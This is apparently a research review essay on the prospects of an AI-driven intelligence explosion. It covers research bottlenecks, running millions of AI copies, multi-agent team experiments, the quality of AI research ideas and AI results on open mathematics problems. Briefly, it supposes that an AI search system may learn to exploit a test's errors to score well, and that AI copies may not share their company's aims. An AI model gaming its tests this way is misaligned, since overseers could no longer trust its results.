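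In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, leaving aside the computing power needed for experiments. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. If AI became only more efficient, the tasks it could not do would hold up the rest of the research, while AI that became only more capable would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

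An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 from both kinds of improvement, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what AI contributes. Tadepalli puts the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. When he varied the uncertain numbers at random, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them, so on his figures AI research lacks cheap labour more often than ability. A shortage of experiments could still prevent the explosion in any of these simulations.

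*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes experimental computing power among several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data, and the chips for running and training models. In its central calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The current figure, roughly calculated from AI engineers' reports, is about 9 per cent, though it appears to be rising. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasted, because the bottlenecks could become more or less severe.

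In the 2025 note, Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined this as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, in under a year and without new hardware. He thought a shortage of computing power would probably matter only after a large initial acceleration. The later estimates give no strong reason to move far from that range, because nobody has yet measured well the extent to which thinking can replace experiments.

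### From research to the whole economy

Faster research in one field would not raise living standards by the same multiple, because slowly improving industries would still hold back the economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", since weak tasks also hold back each field of research. If AI made software ten times as good every year and left construction unchanged, people would spend more and more of their income on housing.

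Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the economy as a combination of physical work and intelligence. A restaurant, for example, needs both a cook and a recipe. If the two inputs are complements, additional intelligence adds less and less output while physical capacity stays the same, however fast AI improves, but if they are substitutes, output can keep growing as AI expands. In the main simulation, wages first rise because automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs.

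The saturation rests more on an assumption than on new evidence. Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from research on labour and capital in manufacturing. That research is by the same economists Erdil and Barnett cite, so neither argument is independent support for the other. Kording and Marinescu also mention studies in which people with higher IQs were not proportionately more successful. These studies concern differences within the human range, and personal success is a poor measure of what a person adds to science.

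Their division also differs from the one between insight and execution. Intelligence in their model covers everything people can do remotely, including bookkeeping and scheduling, and they note that 60 per cent of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If returns to intelligence, defined this broadly, saturate, cheap office labour would hit the same limit as genius. Erdil and Barnett's forecast of very fast growth would then require AI to take over physical work too.

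*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies how such limits worked in the past, using a model in which every task is a possible weak link. It estimates that the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than all other sources of productivity combined. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their actual pace, essentially all growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared.

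This result strongly favours breadth, and it agrees with Benjamin Jones's finding that AI must take over many tasks before great skill at any of them makes much difference. It doesn't show that ideas were unimportant, since someone had to invent each machine. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti account for invention by keeping the list of tasks fixed and letting the methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model treats the idea for the tractor as a more productive way to till, but an idea that made tilling unnecessary would be harder to include.

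Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward, with automation speeding up both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 per cent a year or more, but slowly at first. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They try one version in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, and another in which people keep a small set of tasks forever. The two versions give similar results for the first 75 years.

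Jones and Tonetti call the paper very preliminary and warn that the numbers will change, in part because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. They also calibrated the simulation to the history of automation, in which machines took over tasks gradually and each new kind of machine needed its own inventors, factories and buyers. A single AI system that learned most office and research tasks within a few years would have no precedent in that history. The model is therefore better evidence of how much the remaining tasks can hold back growth than of how long AI will take to automate them.

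## What could millions of AI copies do that one brilliant system could not?

A company that trains an AI system able to do research or manage an office can run many copies of it at once, which no employer can do with a person. Whether the copies would achieve more than a single, much more intelligent system depends on how the work can be divided and how well they cooperate.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a system running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that need not be remarkable individually but together far outperform any existing organisation in a wide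 range of fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

Bostrom expected collective superintelligence to do best on problems that split easily into parts, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. He thought a quality superintelligence might solve problems that no number of ordinary minds could. These forms of superintelligence match insight and execution only loosely, since a laboratory could have a thousand ordinary minds look for ideas or one brilliant mind plan a factory.

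### What a company could do with copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel argues that forecasters pay too much attention to how smart each AI model will be. He thinks they neglect AI's collective advantages, which come from being digital and have "nothing to do with raw IQ". He imagines a company in which AI systems fill every job, including management, and can do almost anything a person can. He is only 25 per cent sure that his description is roughly right.

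The simplest advantage is copying. Companies now spend years finding and training good staff. An automated company could train one excellent AI engineer and run a million copies, each with the same skills and unwritten knowledge. It would pay for the training only once, so it could afford to teach the engineer every program it uses. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand different projects.

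Patel expects copying to change management even more than other work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, so the company has 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace them all, review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation according to a single plan. This could be valuable even if the original were only competent, because copies would add management time. Directors' lack of time was one reason good practices lapsed in the Indian textile plants.

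Merging would let the company collect what its copies learn. A chief executive today relies on reports that other people have filtered. A central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, through written summaries or changes to the model's parameters, and pass the lessons on to all the copies. Much of the administrative work in a large organisation is moving knowledge between people through meetings, handovers and training courses, and merging would make a lot of it unnecessary.

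The company could also scale each role up or down, because the only expense of filling it would be computing power. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on its central AI, which could simulate the results of many different strategies before choosing one. Routine jobs could go to smaller, specialised copies. Developers already make such models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A successful company could also reproduce itself in new industries, which companies staffed by people have never done reliably.

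Patel goes too far in separating these advantages from intelligence. His examples are copies of Pichai, Elon Musk and the celebrated Google engineer Jeff Dean. Much of the value of a million Jeff Deans comes from the original's ability. A company that made 30,000 copies of a manager with poor judgement would repeat that manager's mistakes in every department. Patel's argument works better as a claim that ability is worth far more once a company can reproduce it.

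Patel also assumes that the copies would share the company's aims and almost never misunderstand one another. Being digital doesn't guarantee either. He expects conflicts of interest to get worse at the top, where an AI that knew everything about the company would answer to shareholders who knew almost nothing about it.

### How many copies could run at once?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) therefore start from projected shipments of this memory between 2025 and 2027. They calculate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 it could supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI estimates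 that 33 million to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models.

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. On that basis, Li and Bye equate these agents with about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. NVIDIA reports that each GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents in a benchmark, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. At the GB300's rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. With the most capable models, each of those chips would run only about one to five agents. A data centre's owner therefore has to choose between a few very capable agents and many ordinary ones.

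These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay the hardware, and they count all of it as available for agents, although companies also need chips for training and experiments. A fifth of the chips would run 7 million to 34 million of the most capable agents.

The world's capacity to run agents has nevertheless been growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from a model that predicts chip performance. When Epoch AI checked those predictions with Kimi K3, another open model, a GB300 chip achieved about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

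The count also depends on what makes an agent equivalent to a worker. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They got about 100,000, some 500 times fewer, when they instead assumed that each worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

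AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That would combine all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, but it would require large further gains in efficiency. The copies' many hours of activity also may not produce competent work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it had tested on real tasks from its own work met the standard it expects of an employee.

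### Why a million copies would not work a million times as fast

Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many workers are available. If a share s of a project must happen in sequence and N copies divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Amdahl's law applies here too. If 5 per cent of the project has to be done in sequence, a hundred copies make the project about 17 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast, because that 5 per cent still takes as long as before.

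Faster thinking can sometimes raise this limit. If the sequential steps consist of reasoning, a system that thinks 50 times as fast shortens them too, and the limit rises from 20 to 1,000, but it stays at 20 if the steps consist of waiting for cells to grow. In AI research, a training run contains long chains of calculations that depend on earlier results, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one indefinitely.

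Copies can also waste effort by doing the same work, since making the same discovery twice is worth no more than making it once. Economists often represent this loss by assuming that N researchers have the effect of N^λ researchers, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anyone else's work. The table shows how quickly the loss grows.

| Copies | Speed-up if 5% is sequential | Effective researchers, λ = 0.5 | Effective researchers, λ = 0.75 |
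|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

A million copies would still greatly enlarge most fields. If a field with 10,000 human researchers gained a million AI researchers of equal ability, its workforce would grow 101-fold. Effective effort would rise about tenfold at a λ of 0.5 and 32-fold at 0.75. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology could therefore happen even with a great deal of duplicated work, as long as laboratories and experiments can keep up.

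A constant λ may still be too optimistic. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that under this formula enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore proposes that existing tools and coordination methods limit how much research effort can be used at any moment. Better software for organising teams of AI agents is one way to raise that limit.

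In Trammell's proposal, whether AI software progress explodes depends on how quickly methods of dividing up research improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but he notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly these methods can improve.

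The third limit is that the copies are alike. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of error one time in ten. If ten reviewers make independent mistakes, they all overlook the same error only once in ten billion cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they all overlook it one time in ten, and nine of the reviews add nothing. Copies doing research may likewise all neglect the same promising idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with him about it for decades.

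AI developers could reduce this problem by training copies differently, and Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones. But training copies differently would conflict with part of Patel's proposal, because constantly merging a company's copies would make them more alike. Copies can coordinate more easily than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time improvement when AI researchers replace human ones.

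These limits matter much less when the work consists of separate jobs. If a million customers have unrelated billing questions, a company can assign one copy to each. The copies don't have to wait for one another, and each answer is useful regardless of the others. The copies still share blind spots, so the same mistake could affect thousands of bills. Even so, large numbers of copies are better suited to much routine labour than to one difficult research problem.

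### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In the simplest structure, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In others, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work, the agents debated with one another, or the team combined both methods.

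The table shows how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did than a single agent on each benchmark.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

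Financial analysis was easy to divide because agents could examine different sources at the same time. With a coordinator, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depended on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

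Unchecked errors also hurt some teams. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than 45 per cent of the tasks. On benchmarks like these, teams would therefore help smarter models less. However, the statistical model behind this finding explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance. The two computing benchmarks used just 20 tasks for each combination, and the newest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

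A more basic limitation is that the experiment fixed the total computation budget, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. It tested whether dividing a given amount of computation among several agents improves results, not what happens when a company has far more computation. The agents also communicated through messages, whereas Patel expects copies to exchange their internal representations directly. The results are good evidence that current teams waste effort on sequential tasks, but they provide only weak evidence about a future company of merged copies.

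*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests what happens as teams grow. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because they have to keep one another informed. The number of possible pairs grows from 28 with eight workers to almost 500,000 with a thousand.

In the 2026 experiment, teams of AI agents developed applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more because coordination took up a growing share of the work. This suggests that about eight agents was the most economical size for that way of organising them. A company in a hurry might still prefer a larger team, and a better division of the work could change the best size.

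### When search can replace insight

Millions of copies can also search for ideas by trying out many of them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs in this way. A person provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores its output. Language models propose changes, and the system scores each new version and uses the most promising ones as starting points for further changes. A fast model supplies many proposals, while a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.

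One of the problems was how to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applied twice, it handles four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works even when the matrices contain complex numbers. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says this rule recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

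The new multiplication method counts as an insight by the definition used so far, even though much of the work that produced it was repetitive trial and error. But AlphaEvolve did not choose the problem or invent the test, and Strassen had already opened up the question by showing that it was possible to beat the usual method.

The quality of the proposals mattered as well. In DeepMind's comparisons, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a smaller model. Making more proposals can't compensate unless they are much better than random, because there are far too many possibilities to try. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter AI model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

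Suppose that AI systems propose 100,000 treatments and one in 10,000 works, so about ten will work. If a computer can check each one in a second, 100 computers can find all ten in 17 minutes. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, 100 laboratories need 83 years. In the second case, someone who can tell in advance which proposals are worth testing is still extremely valuable, because the search is too slow to replace that insight.

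A quick but imperfect test would still leave months of laboratory work. If it accepts every good treatment and 1 per cent of the bad ones, it passes about 1,000 useless treatments along with the ten good ones. The 100 laboratories would then need about ten months, which is far less than 83 years but far more than 17 minutes. A system that keeps adjusting its proposals to score well may also learn to exploit the test's errors, leaving the laboratories even more useless treatments to rule out.

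Business decisions often have the same problem. Patel's central AI could compare thousands of strategies in simulation, but he accepts that its plans would still need testing against actual profits and losses, which can take years to appear. More accurate simulations would speed up checking in both business and science. Trammell lists an accurate factory simulator as one tool that would let more researchers work in parallel, because they could test many changes at once without stopping production. Its builders would first have to compare its predictions with results from a real factory.

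## Are today's AI systems better at having research ideas or at carrying them out?

Most research ideas take far longer to test than the programs AlphaEvolve proposes. Testing a new way of instructing a language model, for example, means building it, choosing test data and comparing it with existing methods, which can take weeks. Evaluators have therefore usually asked experts to read and score AI-generated ideas. In one such study, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that the model's lead disappeared after people carried out the ideas.

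### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues gave each of 43 researchers an unsigned idea, chosen at random from the topics that researcher preferred. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording its instructions or arranging its steps to get better answers, such as ones with less bias or fewer factual errors.

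The participants had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the test data but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts scored the papers and the code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers had given the same ideas as written proposals.

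| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four measures. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and almost nothing on the others. The difference between the two groups' losses was statistically significant on all four measures.

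The human ideas also ended with higher scores, but this doesn't establish that they were better. Si and colleagues collected 181 reviews, four or five for each project. When each review is counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure in the table except novelty. However, reviews of the same project are not independent, because a badly run experiment lowers all of their scores. When Si and colleagues treated each project as one observation, none of the differences in the final scores was significant.

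Unequal effort might explain part of the result. Participants spent an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea. But reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups, and found that the projects followed the original ideas about equally closely. In six projects based on AI ideas, participants saved time and money by replacing the planned human evaluators with automatic scoring, which made some results less convincing. The conclusions did not change when those six projects were excluded.

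The scores are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 could propose, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old and prompting is a small part of AI research. But an untested idea is equally hard to judge whichever model wrote it.

### Why ideas are hard to judge on paper

Reviewers of an untested idea often score it as if it will work. One wrote that an AI proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. A reviewer who saw the results of another AI project gave it a low score because its elaborate method did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

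Suppose an ambitious idea has a 20 per cent chance of working and would earn 8 points if it did, while a modest idea has a 60 per cent chance and would earn 6. A failed project earns 2. Reviewers who assume both ideas will work prefer the ambitious one by 8 to 6. Once people have carried out many ideas of both kinds, the ambitious ones average 3.2 points and the modest ones 4.4. Scores would decline like those in the table if a language model had learned to write exciting proposals but not to tell which methods tend to work. In the experiment, scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly related. The AI ideas that had seemed more exciting on paper tended to seem less exciting after execution.

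Published ideas have a further advantage over first proposals, because researchers have revised them in response to results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces these revisions in eight projects. In one, researchers wanted a program to turn tables of facts into sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. They began with an existing design that can either compose a word or copy one from the table. After their first results, they concluded that copying is easy to learn from so few examples but composing language isn't. The final idea, which therefore came partly from execution, was to keep the copying part and replace the composing part with a language model already trained on other text.

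Li and Chen also compared 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge given only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

### Models favour a few kinds of idea

A model could write many reasonable proposals that are all similar, and scoring them one at a time would not reveal this. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers on machine learning and the natural sciences with proposals from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven categories by the gap they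 addressed and seven by their method.

Only 12.1 per cent of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and in 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models' ideas. Chen and colleagues measured the overall difference with the formula

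distance = ½ × the sum of |human share − model share| over all categories

This gives the proportion of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. When ideas were sorted by the gap each addressed, the closest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35 per cent. When they were sorted by method, it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 21 per cent.

Connecting existing work is a good way to make a discovery, and the inventors of the transformer did much the same. The models' individual ideas could also be specific. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a precise obstacle, slightly above the human ideas at 2.56. The narrow range of the models' ideas matters more for a laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model, because the copies may keep proposing similar projects.

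The design of the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models saw only a handful of works that had led to one particular paper and were told to look for gaps across them, which encourages proposals to connect those works. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first drafts. A model sorted the ideas, and its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on 150 papers, but Chen and colleagues had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. They also did not test whether any of the new ideas would work.

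### Two research projects carried out by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole projects instead. They found two groups of researchers who had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made it public. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, but not the paper or its findings, and had to write its own paper.

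Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the internet. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The paper on personas received a 2 and the one on tables received a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven project collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

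The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both reviewers noted that they resembled the original authors' early approaches. The agents did worse when they had to decide what to do with early results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, abandoned each after a small failed experiment, and decided to write a paper reporting that the approach did not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's work, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

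Criticism did not help the agents recover. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised but listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They had adequate starting ideas and strong technical execution but poor research taste.

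Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each reviewer had worked on a different answer to the same question. They had spent months on their own studies, so a person given six days might have failed too. But the agents left money and time unused, which suggests that more of either would not have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

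They also don't know how much of AI development requires open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a fixed measure. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a fixed measure, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. Agents with poor judgement about open questions may therefore still be able to do much of the in-house work that AI companies report automating.

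### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have recently found ideas in mathematics that people had missed. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques were used to solve other important problems. Such a widely useful technique counts as an insight by Yudkowsky's definition.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) measures more systematically how often such successes happen. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, 652 of which remained unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. To solve one, an AI system had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

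In the benchmark run, five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, which brought the number of problems Astra solved to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 because so many failed. A system that could predict which problems it could solve would have saved most of that money.

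These results may understate Astra's ability to find ideas, because writing a proof in Lean can take an enormous amount of execution. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. A model in the benchmark could have found the right argument and then run out of money while formalising it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source by 29 October. Many of them came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.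 The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after publication because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. It also corrected 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof,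 according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A correct solution to an open problem is not always an insight. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems had attracted little attention and needed only modest effort to solve. Some AI-written solutions are also so hard to read that experts can't learn from them. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Such a proof may settle a question, but others can't use its method until someone explains it.

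Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can only execute other people's ideas. In some cases the usual division of labour was reversed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced an earlier set of results in August 2026, states that the model generated the mathematical arguments while people at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

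### Why mathematics may be a special case

Lean can quickly check whether an AI system's proof is valid. The system can therefore discard a thousand bad arguments without using a mathematician's time, and developers can reward it for valid proofs during training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable test of research quality could bring similarly rapid progress in AI research. The AI reviewers in their experiment rejected both papers, but both were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the reviewers could recognise a good one.

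With a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained in a report on OpenAI's August results. But these checks are usually much quicker than finding the proof. Tests in biology are slow, so a system there can't make up for poor judgement as easily by trying thousands of ideas.

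Erdős problems are also precisely stated, so a system that solves one hasn't had to decide what to study. The research questions in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were much looser, so an agent had to decide what would count as an answer, which evidence would be convincing and when to abandon an approach. OpenAI's October release might include some progress on choosing questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of some of the problems, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

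Good evidence from the laboratory sciences is scarcer. MIT has disowned a widely cited 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who was a student there, so the paper is not evidence.

### Who had the idea?

Even when a result is correct, outsiders may not be able to tell how much of the idea came from the AI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

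If the allegation is true, the model may have mainly completed and checked other people's work; otherwise, it may have found the central idea itself. OpenAI did have one useful piece of outside information. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them. Such a rumour makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a problem that might otherwise have seemed hopeless, even though it contains no mathematics.

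A similar dispute arose in biology the same month, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude's contribution was closer to execution if those findings already pointed to the discovery, but would count as insight if they were puzzling observations that Claude was the first to explain. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the group had concluded before it used Claude, what it told the model and what the model added.

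Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers were not yet public and recording what the agents received. AI companies rarely publish such complete records with their announcements. For its October manuscripts, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families of results and did not release the prompts.

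## Now that AI writes most of the code in some AI companies, how much faster does their research go?

AI companies offer a good test of what automating execution can achieve, because agents now do much of their programming while people still choose most of the research. If programming was the main limit on progress, these companies' models should now be improving many times faster than before. If ideas, computing power or human attention mattered more, progress should have sped up far less than programming did.

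### What the companies report

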